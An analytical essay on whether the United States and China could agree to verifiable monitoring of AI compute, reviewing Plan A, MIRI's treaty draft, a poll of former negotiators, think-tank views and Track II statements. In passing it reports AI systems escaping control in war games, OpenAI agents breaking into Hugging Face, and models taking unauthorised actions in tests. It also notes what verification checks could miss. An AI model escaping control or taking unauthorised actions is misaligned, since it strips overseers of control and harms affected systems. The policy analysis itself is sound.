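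*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, doubts that China will come to think it is losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. A rising power might not think it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid decline. Kokotajlo conceded that his argument about China's motives would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both governments have to want a deal at the same time.

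According to the same critique, Plan A explains how each country could destroy the other's compute but not how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. Kokotajlo replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure.

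Under MIRI's draft, a threshold stays where it is if the council cannot agree to change it. This rule favours the existing ban, so it may appeal less to a country that expects to benefit from new technology. The country that is behind might also fear staying behind for decades.

Governments might also reject mutual destruction out of fear. No instrument can detect that an AI project has become dangerous the way radar detects missiles in flight, so a government might fear that its rival would destroy its data centres by mistake or for some unrelated gain. Friedman thinks a false alarm could push each side to strike first. He also objects that Canada and Mongolia, which would host the exposed data centres, have interests of their own.

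The authors want to be able to destroy new compute because a collapse should not leave either side in a worse race than the one it left. This matters most to the leader. Let R be what racing is worth to a government now, s the chance that the deal survives, and L what the government would lose if a collapse left it worse off than racing from the start. The deal is worth signing if

s(1 − R) > (1 − s)L.

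If every impairment counts as a collapse, s is 52%. A government that values racing at 0.96 would then sign only if L were below about 0.04, while one that values racing at 0.41 would accept a loss of up to 0.64. The leader has little to gain from a deal, so even a small chance of ending up worse off could deter it. If collapse restored the old race, L would be zero and the risk of collapse would not affect the choice. But published algorithms would still be public after a collapse, so destroying chips could not restore the American lead in methods.

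### How much the plan asks of Washington

In the scenario, America "makes only good choices", as Astral Codex Ten puts it, while other countries behave as they naturally would. This assumption is deliberate and is meant to show what good policy might achieve, so the scenario is not evidence that the United States would consent.

Friedman writes that an actual president would face private companies that own the laboratories and data centres, a Congress that controls money and legislation, courts that would hear claims about property and constitutional rights, and a Senate that would have to consent to any formal treaty. Friedman thinks Plan A in effect gives each country the other's strengths, so that America can direct its industry as China does and China becomes as open to auditors as America is.

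Kokotajlo argues that governments can change quickly, though he does not claim that they will make good decisions by default. He cites the Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation and then ordered a halt to the deployment of an Anthropic model over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. This is decent evidence that alarm can overcome a general dislike of regulation. But the administration was using its own power over an American company. Letting Chinese auditors into American data centres would require it to give up power, and probably to persuade Congress.

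Privacy could also cause problems at home. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the monitoring equipment would give governments access to people's conversations with AI systems, and that only a small amount of computing would be exempt from record-keeping. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. The two governments might still drop the privacy protections, since neither needs them to check on the other.

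According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This reverses the Baruch Plan, in which the leader asked its rival to reveal its resources first, and it lets the United States begin without Chinese consent. He expects China to slow down too, because much of its progress follows from American progress. This is compatible with MIRI's estimate that China would catch up within six months of an American pause, since China could catch up before it ran out of American advances to copy. But American officials would have to accept losing the lead before China had promised anything.

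### Whether monitoring would be ready in time

Alexander says the equipment for monitoring whitesites would take one or two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the first installation would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Cost is unlikely to prevent the monitoring. But Friedman reports that the project's own assessment found that core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring either had not started or was behind schedule. In the scenario, the two countries go from early prototypes to near-complete accounting of the world's AI compute in about three years.

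Kokotajlo's war games suggest that leaders may not leave that much time. His team has run about 100, and he says that the United States and China quite often agree on a drastic shutdown, though not in most games. They usually do so only after an AI system has escaped control. If real leaders waited as long, they would have to rely on inspectors and on switching off data centres, whatever the state of the technology.

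Both groups therefore want preparation to begin now. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their agreement that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Kokotajlo wants chip tracking, limits on the share of compute that companies use for research, and work on verification devices. Friedman would also build up gradually, starting with notifications and visits to declared civilian sites, with some relief from export controls in return. He differs mainly in treating the full agreement as a distant possibility. Starting small would let each government see how the other behaves, but a government that accepts notifications might still refuse resident inspectors.

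The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that a US government AI centre and industry lead a consortium to build and test verification technology, including a fully verifiable data centre. This would partly answer the objection about readiness, and the United States could do it without China's consent. But IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally, and that the United States extend its lead in AI. China would therefore have reason to ask whether the consortium's equipment was meant to verify an agreement or to help the United States compete.

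## What former negotiators and China specialists judged feasible in 2026

MIRI's draft and Plan A start from the dangers of AI and derive what governments would have to agree to. Former diplomats tend to start from what earlier talks with Beijing achieved, and they expect much less. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, compared the two outlooks in a small poll that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in September 2026.

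Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in US-China talks under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue could lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

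Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was the use of new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

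- the risk that AI models could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

Kimmel names five topics in the text, counting open-source software, and neither compute nor verification is among them. If either was one of the other seven, the former officials rated its feasibility at 50% or below.

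Kimmel took some of the twelve subjects from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), which looked for those on which talks were most likely to make progress. It recommends discussing, among other things, technical standards for reliability and for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. So the former officials were pessimistic even though the list leaned towards manageable subjects.

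### What thirteen ratings can show

Kimmel's method note does not explain how ratings from 1 to 5 became percentages. One rule would count 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%, so an average of 3 would become 50%. Another would divide the average by 5, so an average of 2.5 would become 50%. A third would take the share of people who rated a topic 4 or 5. The table shows the results of all three rules for made-up ratings from seven people.

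| Ratings | Average | 1 counts as 0%, 5 as 100% | Average divided by 5 | Share who gave 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people give 4, three give 1 | 2.7 | 43% | 54% | 57% |
| Six people give 3, one gives 4 | 3.1 | 54% | 63% | 14% |

Both the choice of rule and one respondent's rating can change which topics pass 50%. If one former official raised a topic's rating from 2 to 4, its score would rise by 7 percentage points under the first rule. Kimmel says the two successful topics only "eked out" more than 50%, so replacing one of the seven officials might have produced a different pair. A score of 50% also doesn't necessarily mean an even chance, unless Kimmel told respondents that a 3 meant one.

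Kimmel found the officials through professional contacts and the Track II group through contacts and referrals. Both groups are probably unusual. People who negotiated with China in those years saw many talks fail, often for reasons unrelated to the subject, and may expect AI talks to fail too. People who take part in Track II talks presumably think they are worthwhile, and are likely to refer a pollster to others who agree. The Chinese experts they meet are also the ones most willing to discuss AI safety. None of the seven officials was Chinese, so the poll is at best indirect evidence about what Beijing would accept.

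Respondents were also judging dialogue, which is much easier to achieve than monitoring. A dialogue could make meaningful progress on compute if the two sides agreed on what counts as an AI chip, even if neither had consented to be checked. A government risks little by joining a dialogue, whereas admitting inspectors has an obvious downside. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first responded coolly to the Biden administration's idea of AI talks, then agreed partly because it saw little downside. Kimmel expects no treaty in the near term.

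The failures that Kimmel lists help explain the officials' low ratings. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Monitoring would be vulnerable too, since a dispute over Taiwan could interrupt inspections as easily as it did climate talks.

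Another of the failures, if anything, supports monitoring chips, because it involved an agreement that depended on judging intent, which inspectors don't need to do to count chips. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking with the intent of helping their own companies. The promise did not last, and Kimmel notes that neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

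### Whether China will negotiate before it catches up

Plan A offers Cold War arms control as a model for AI, but Kimmel thinks China's current nuclear policy is a closer parallel. China appears to be racing to match the American arsenal and declining to negotiate limits while it is behind. If it treats AI the same way, it will want to catch up before accepting any limits, and it may see a proposal made before then as a covert attempt to contain it.

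On this argument, consent depends largely on how far behind China is, and estimates of that gap vary greatly with what is measured. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects most of the current estimates, including figures from IFP and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The last row is Bessent's opinion of 20 November, as The Straits Times reported it.

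| What is compared | China's gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly released models | About 7 months | Epoch's average, with most other estimates close to it |
| All models, including unreleased ones | About 9 months | The ChinaTalk author's guess that American companies hold back their best models for longer |
| Models, if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones | 13 to 14 months | Mainly IFP's calculation from compute |
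| Compute available to the leading developers | About 16 to 1 | IFP, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Chip-making | "Probably many years" | The view of one American official |

IFP reasons that 16 times as much compute should by itself put American developers about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, in which they train their models on the answers of American ones. If equal multiples of compute add equal amounts of time to the lead, a fourfold advantage would put American developers only 6.5 months ahead before distillation. China could then halve the gap between its models and America's with only a quarter of America's compute.

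China's AI models are arguably near parity with American ones already. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the American frontier. China is still far from parity in compute, though. Kimmel's argument therefore applies more strongly to compute monitoring than to AI talks in general, because monitoring would measure the resource in which China is furthest behind. American researchers already publish estimates of the compute ratio between the two countries, but an inventory would also show how quickly China was catching up.

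China may come close to parity in models without ever reaching it, because distillation helps a developer reproduce what existing models can do but not go beyond them. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If those safeguards and Washington's November limits on renting chips abroad both work, the gap in models could widen towards 13 months.

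Kimmel's argument implies that Beijing would then wait longer. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks China would be more willing to make a deal if it believed it was losing. There is no known offer of reciprocal monitoring to China, so the events of 2026 can't settle which of them is right.

The nuclear parallel also has limits, because a country can maintain nuclear parity for decades with the same warheads, while one that catches up in AI could fall behind again within a year. Beijing may therefore never reach a stable position from which it feels ready to negotiate. Even if it did, it might not accept inspectors, since parity in the SALT talks produced limits that the superpowers could check without them.

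China may also be reluctant because it does not think a crisis is imminent. In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, writes that Chinese companies, which have less compute and see slower progress, think AI that rapidly improves itself is still a long way off. Policymakers seem to share that view, and worry more about deepfakes of leaders, dependence on chatbots and social instability. Chan asks why they would agree to slow down in that case. If he is right, catching up would not by itself make China willing. It might help indirectly, though, since Chinese developers with more compute might see alarming behaviour in their own systems sooner.

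American demand for monitoring also depends on the gap. The ChinaTalk article concludes that the United States could slow its own development without necessarily losing its lead, partly because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. An administration that believed this could regulate at home and would have less need to monitor Chinese data centres. Bessent evidently does not believe it, since he said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

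### Where the think tanks put monitoring

Bessent's position seems to require a way to check whether China had paused, but the think tanks that advised the two governments around the 2026 summits did not recommend starting with one. They wrote mostly about what the new AI dialogue should discuss, so readers often have to infer their views on monitoring from what they leave for later.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) makes the most restrictive proposal, a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiation, and explicitly rejects an arms-control-style deal. Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment commentary, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), treats binding agreements as a bonus, not the immediate goal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts a flexible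 set of channels and small measures rather than a single arms control treaty. In German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch hopes that talks now could prepare for more serious coordination in later years.

| Source | What should come first | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander (Brookings) | Sharing practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability | Dismissed for this dialogue |
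| Sheehan (Carnegie) | Sharing emerging threats and methods of testing for dangerous capabilities | Deferred along with all binding agreements |
| Asia Society | Technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, over at least one to two years | Deferred, since neither government could yet carry out an agreement |
| German Marshall Fund | Channels that will be needed when the risks grow | Deferred by implication |
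| Center for American Progress | A hotline, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, open safety research and a joint presidential statement | Deferred, though the working group would discuss restrictions |
| Xiao (Tsinghua) | Action against misuse by non-state actors, emergency contact points and a technical working group | Left out of a deliberately modest agenda |

Welch expected little from the September summit, and Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) at the Center for European Policy Analysis expected little agreement in *AI Safety*. They were right, but it is not hard to predict that a US-China summit will produce few results, and a correct forecast about one summit is little evidence of what either government might accept in five years.

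Sheehan explains his reasons most fully. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible right now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems because that serves its own security. This plan needs no monitoring, since neither country promises the other anything. Sheehan relies instead on the judgement of the officials who meet. The Americans could not take Chinese assurances on trust, but he thinks it often becomes clear in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

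That is a reasonable way to judge expertise, but it works poorly for judging conduct, because a well-informed official could describe an excellent safety test that a company had skipped. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

He also opposes trading chips for safety, because safety work would fail if a government did it only as a half-hearted concession. MacCarthy and Schonander would likewise keep export controls off the table, and Kimmel would leave them to economic talks. This advice makes sense for research, which depends on people wanting to solve the problem, but less for monitoring, because inspectors can still count chips in a state that admits them grudgingly. Looser chip controls are also the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return, so ruling out the trade makes Beijing less likely to consent.

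### One failed meeting, several explanations

Several of these assessments draw on the only earlier official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, but they disagree about why it achieved so little. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society says that the talks sorely lacked technical expertise, and that the channel lapsed when the American president changed, mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff had run it.

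The accounts conflict on whether the American delegation had real technical expertise, and they lead to different forecasts. If poor staffing was the problem, two better-prepared delegations might make much more progress. If China came mainly to win relief from export controls, better experts would not help much unless the US government was willing to discuss the controls.

Asia Society bases its whole analysis on the idea that the people who understand advanced AI are not the ones with authority. In Washington, much of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. The Treasury leads the talks but has few staff working on AI. In Beijing, the foreign and commerce ministries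 can negotiate but cannot direct the military, security and planning bodies that would have to carry out a deal.

Monitoring compute by counting chips would take less expertise than deciding whether a model is dangerous, but more power over the chips' owners. Asia Society notes that when the Chinese government tried to inventory the data that companies hold, firms reportedly resisted. If Beijing struggles to list its companies' data for its own purposes, it might also struggle to give foreigners an accurate list of the companies' chips.

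Asia Society also doubts that any single event will demonstrate AI's danger and focus attention on it as the first atomic test did for nuclear weapons in 1945, because private companies build AI and spread it through many fields at once. It published this view in June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The limited official response to that breach has so far been consistent with this view.

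### Conditions set in Beijing

The Center for American Progress comes closest to recommending limits on AI. It wanted the September talks to consider ways to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow the development of the most advanced models. Governments have since promised the hotline it asked for and another round of talks, but not a discussion of pacing.

The Center saw an opening in a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which many people read as Beijing's terms for the talks. CCTV wrote that discussions should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington must first prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. It also asked whether the United States shouldn't investigate companies such as Anthropic and have third parties audit them before asking China for restrictions. The Center replied that the United States has mostly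 met this demand, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

This is too generous, because an audit under Illinois law would give China no access of its own. The post is more useful as a sign that Beijing would want the leading country to go first, the reverse of the Baruch Plan, although a broadcaster's post commits nobody. The Center also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint testing would be a step towards letting a rival check something, but far short of allowing inspectors into data centres.

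Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are political rather than technical. One of Xiao's conditions for progress is that neither country impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington's November chip rules hardly met that condition. Xiao also faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda. The article reports that Xi urged countries in a July speech to set up "technological monitoring" of AI. He listed it alongside laws and emergency response systems, so he presumably meant that each country should monitor its own industry.

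Official Chinese comments on a slowdown have been harsher than Xiao's article. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI development and for tighter chip controls on China so that American companies could keep their lead. The Chinese foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China.

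In their November article *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Sheehan and Zhuang dispute some observers' conclusion that China had rejected all cooperation on safety. They argue that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly about slowing down. They found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts, some of whom doubted Amodei's motives while others doubted that his plan would work. Some influential members of the policy community told them of growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response.

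That last finding rests on private conversations that readers cannot check, and people interested in slowing down may not agree to inspection. The distinction between scepticism and rejection still matters for monitoring, because verification could reassure people who doubt that a joint slowdown would work by letting China see whether American companies were keeping to it. It would do less to reassure people who think the aim is to hold China back, particularly if the proposal came with new chip controls.

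In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, says a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing models that anyone can download. But judging by Beijing's conduct during Covid-19, she expects it would close itself off and not share what had happened.

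## Track II statements and the joint Chinese-Western paper of November 2026

The Track II participants in Kimmel's poll were more hopeful about most AI topics than the former negotiators. People who attend Track II talks have published joint texts since 2023. In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western authors published a paper on how the United States and China could verify AI commitments.

### How scientists produce a statement

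The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum organises. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The organisers choose a subject and invite scientists and governance specialists, who meet for a few days. At the London meeting in April 2026, participants drafted and signed their text within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In Venice in September 2024, participants wrote their statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). In Beijing in March 2024, participants took their proposals to senior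 Chinese officials on the second day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side.

Outsiders in Venice and Beijing responded to a proposal that the scientists had already written. The officials could easily express enthusiasm at these meetings, since nobody was asking them to do anything yet.

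The organisers also want to change policy, so a statement is a poor measure of opinion. In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), Guest, Aird and Heide advised organisers on how to make these events most effective at reducing large-scale risks. Fynn Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum.

Many Track II talks produce no public text. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology who joined several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. A published statement may therefore leave out the most revealing things participants said.

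Most of the prominent signatories are academics. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the two from 2024. Their signatures are probably better evidence of Beijing's position than of Washington's, because a dean at a leading Chinese state university has good reason not to contradict his government openly, while a professor at Berkeley can sign a statement that the White House strongly opposes. The dean's signature therefore suggests that Beijing will at least tolerate the idea.

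### Five statements and their references to compute

| Meeting | How to check compliance | What it says about compute | Foreign access to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Developers satisfy regulators and admit independent auditors | Governments should monitor large data centres | Not proposed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | An international audit of each country's rules | Governments should register training runs above a threshold | Not proposed |
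| Venice, September 2024 | Research so that states can verify developers' claims, and perhaps each other's | Declarations of large runs and mechanisms on chips, as later possibilities | Not specified |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and a body to coordinate verification methods | Red lines concern what AI systems do | Not specified |
| London, April 2026 | None in Tsinghua's account | None in Tsinghua's account | None in Tsinghua's account |

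The first statement, which accompanied the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, was the most direct about data centres. But it recommended monitoring as part of domestic regulation, so the American and Chinese governments would each watch the sites in their own country without having to show the other anything.

Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that the scientists in Beijing agreed on limits for AI systems, such as never copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also recommended that countries lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. Auditors could judge those rules largely from documents, without entering a data centre.

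The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), went furthest towards monitoring between states. Its signatories wanted research on methods that would first let a government check its own developers and might later let it check another state's declarations of large training runs. They suggested independent audits, software that keeps a trail of records, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called this the most substantive consensus the group had reached.

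Ten months after Yao signed the Venice statement, which mentioned mechanisms on chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the possibility that the H20 could report its location. The summons is compatible with the statement, because the Venice group wanted international teams to develop and test the mechanisms, whereas American lawmakers wanted to impose their own. But it suggests that the statement was a poor guide to Beijing's attitude to monitored chips.

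The Shanghai statement put verification in a heading but applied it to how AI systems behave, which is much harder to check than a number of chips. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the meeting as one about systems that depart from their makers' intentions. The meeting ended the day before China's flagship AI conference opened in the same city. That conference has strong political backing, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and Hinton also met Chinese officials privately. This official welcome shows that Beijing was comfortable with the general subject.

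The London statement was about misuse. Its signatories warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") reports that they called for coordinated prevention.

Compute thus received more attention in the 2023 and 2024 statements than in later ones. It may have become an awkward subject for the Chinese participants once Washington started proposing tracked chips, or each meeting may simply have had its own theme. The statements do not show scientists moving steadily towards accepting foreign inspection.

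Chinese leaders use some of the same language about danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes one who feared that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. He also called for evaluation throughout an AI system's life. MIRI campaigns for a treaty and was looking for promising remarks, but even this one leaves open who would do the evaluating, so a Chinese agency could do all of it.

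### The November 2026 paper

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question that the IDAIS statements mostly left for later. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. Its authors include Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong, as well as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Sören Mindermann of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

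Shih and colleagues' central claim is that verification can help countries pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that others are keeping them, and that for China and the United States this "could expand the scope for cooperation". The claim assumes that both governments already want a commitment. Shih and colleagues offer it in support of "constructive dialogue and mutual learning", and do not predict that either government will consent to anything.

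They draw on past cooperation to identify both limits and possibilities, then ask how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking lacked such a claim because it depended on intent, and an AI agreement would fail in the same way if it only promised that both countries would develop AI responsibly.

"Neither country will build AI that people cannot control" is also too vague to check. Negotiators could replace it with a claim about testing, for example that a company gave a model 1,000 chances to copy itself to another computer and it never succeeded. The inspecting side would need to know that the tests were good and that the model the company later released was the one it had tested. Negotiators could instead use a claim about compute, such as that no training run at a country's declared sites exceeded 10^26 operations during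 the year. The compute claim is easier to measure but further from the original goal, since a smaller run might still produce a dangerous system.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These rely, roughly, on people, mathematics and equipment, respectively. The table applies each to the claim about training runs, using methods from the 2025 technical studies.

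| Approach | A way to check the claim | What the monitored state would have to allow | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Auditors visit the sites, read logs and interview staff | Access to buildings, records and people | A run that staff conceal well |
| Proof-based | The company commits to a record of its work, and a neutral computer reruns samples | Equipment that handles confidential files | Work that the company never recorded |
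| Infrastructure-based | Power meters, network devices or chip features estimate how much computing took place | Devices that the rival trusts, inside the data centre | The purpose of the computing |

On this reading, compute monitoring falls mainly under the infrastructure-based approach, while on-site inspections belong to oversight. The three also match the means that the Venice signatories listed, so the paper seems to build on that earlier consensus. None of the checks in the table would find a data centre that a state had not declared. A mathematical proof that a company did the work it reported does not show that nobody else did any.

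The distinction between approaches matters for predicting Chinese consent. Chatham House is pessimistic because it believes China could not let outsiders see its training processes or model weights, and proof-based methods aim to make that access unnecessary. Dong Ting of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy made a similar case three months earlier in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), which cites a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by American models during controlled tests and argues for safety that others can verify without seeing the weights. So at least one Chinese specialist objects to a particular kind of access rather than to verification itself. It is unknown whether the security ministries make the same distinction.

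Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. After the H20 dispute, Beijing is unlikely to trust a purely American device. Joint work would let engineers from each side look for flaws that the other had left on purpose. It would also soon face legal obstacles, because American researchers have to check whether their work involves items under export control. Those items include encryption software, which many verification devices would need.

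Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical, mutually acceptable ones will first take further research, testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. They present this work as preparation for more capable AI that may call for more ambitious measures.

Most other assessments name conditions that would give a government a new reason to want monitoring, such as a crisis, near-parity or a demonstrated danger. The research and testing listed here would only make monitoring easier to provide. The deciding condition, engagement with the authorities, is also the vaguest. It could mean a briefing for a junior official or permission to put a foreign device in a working data centre.

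The paper is still better evidence than an IDAIS statement in one respect. A scientist can sign a statement about catastrophic risk without considering what inspectors would do, but it is hard to write a paper about US-China verification without addressing what access they would need. Chinese scholars co-wrote this one during a dispute over chips, which suggests that Chinese academics are allowed to write about verification between the two countries. This counts somewhat against the view that Beijing regards verification as an American trap. It is weaker evidence about Washington, because American academics write about arms control with China whether or not the president approves.

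### The research that rivals could share

Two of the authors had already tried to work out which AI research would be safe for rivals to do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a study by 22 researchers including Mindermann, compared four areas of technical work. They asked whether cooperation in each would:

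- advance dangerous AI capabilities in general
- help the rival catch up
- expose sensitive information
- give someone an opportunity to do harm

They concluded that research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols may be particularly suitable. Their examples of the risks help explain why. Some methods for making a model safer also make it more capable, so sharing them could help a competitor. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may involve secret information about such weapons. Researchers can test a power meter or a tamper-proof seal without learning how to make a model more capable or seeing secret weapons information.

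But the study concerns research, which is easier than deployment. Engineers could design a meter together using a rack of ordinary chips and public models. Once a government installed it in a data centre that served its intelligence agencies, the third and fourth risks would return, because the meter might leak information or contain a back door. Bucknall and colleagues mention back doors in jointly built infrastructure. They did not try to identify the most suitable area for cooperation or measure the benefits, and their finding is not evidence that a government would accept the finished device.

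They also distinguish coordination, where parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently, from collaboration, where parties act jointly. The IDAIS statements are coordination, and so would be the parallel safety work that Sheehan recommended, writing for the Carnegie Endowment. Developing a verification device together would be collaboration, which needs more trust, and letting a rival use the device on one's own chips would need still more.

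Some of the study's historical examples involve sensitive technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let each other fly over their territory with agreed sensors. The observed state could inspect the aircraft first or provide its own for the other side to use. A similar rule might suit AI, with China supplying the meters for its data centres if American engineers could examine them. But China never joined the treaty, and the United States and Russia have both left it.

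The study also shows that academic contact can run far ahead of official contact. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, while cooperation between the American and Chinese governments remained much more limited. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* found the same split in 2026. Researchers were still producing joint technical work, and the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March, but the governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. Given these academic ties, one would expect a joint paper whatever the state of official relations.

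The texts are not independent of each other either. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum worked on both the 2025 study and the November paper. He and Ding also co-wrote *Promising Topics*, from which Kimmel took some subjects for the poll. Harack and Trager, who led the Oxford report on verification, also co-wrote the 2025 study.

### Unofficial talks before the 2024 nuclear understanding

Track II dialogue seems to have worked once on AI, which is the best argument for taking it seriously. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* claims more broadly that joint statements from such dialogues have informed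 official negotiations.

Shanahan was there, so his testimony is valuable but not impartial, and we cannot know what would have happened in 2024 without the talks. The understanding required very little of either government. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for such decisions, and China gave up no weapons and accepted no inspectors. Neither side can check whether the other is complying. If Shanahan is right, the episode shows that unofficial talks can help leaders endorse in principle something they were already inclined to do.

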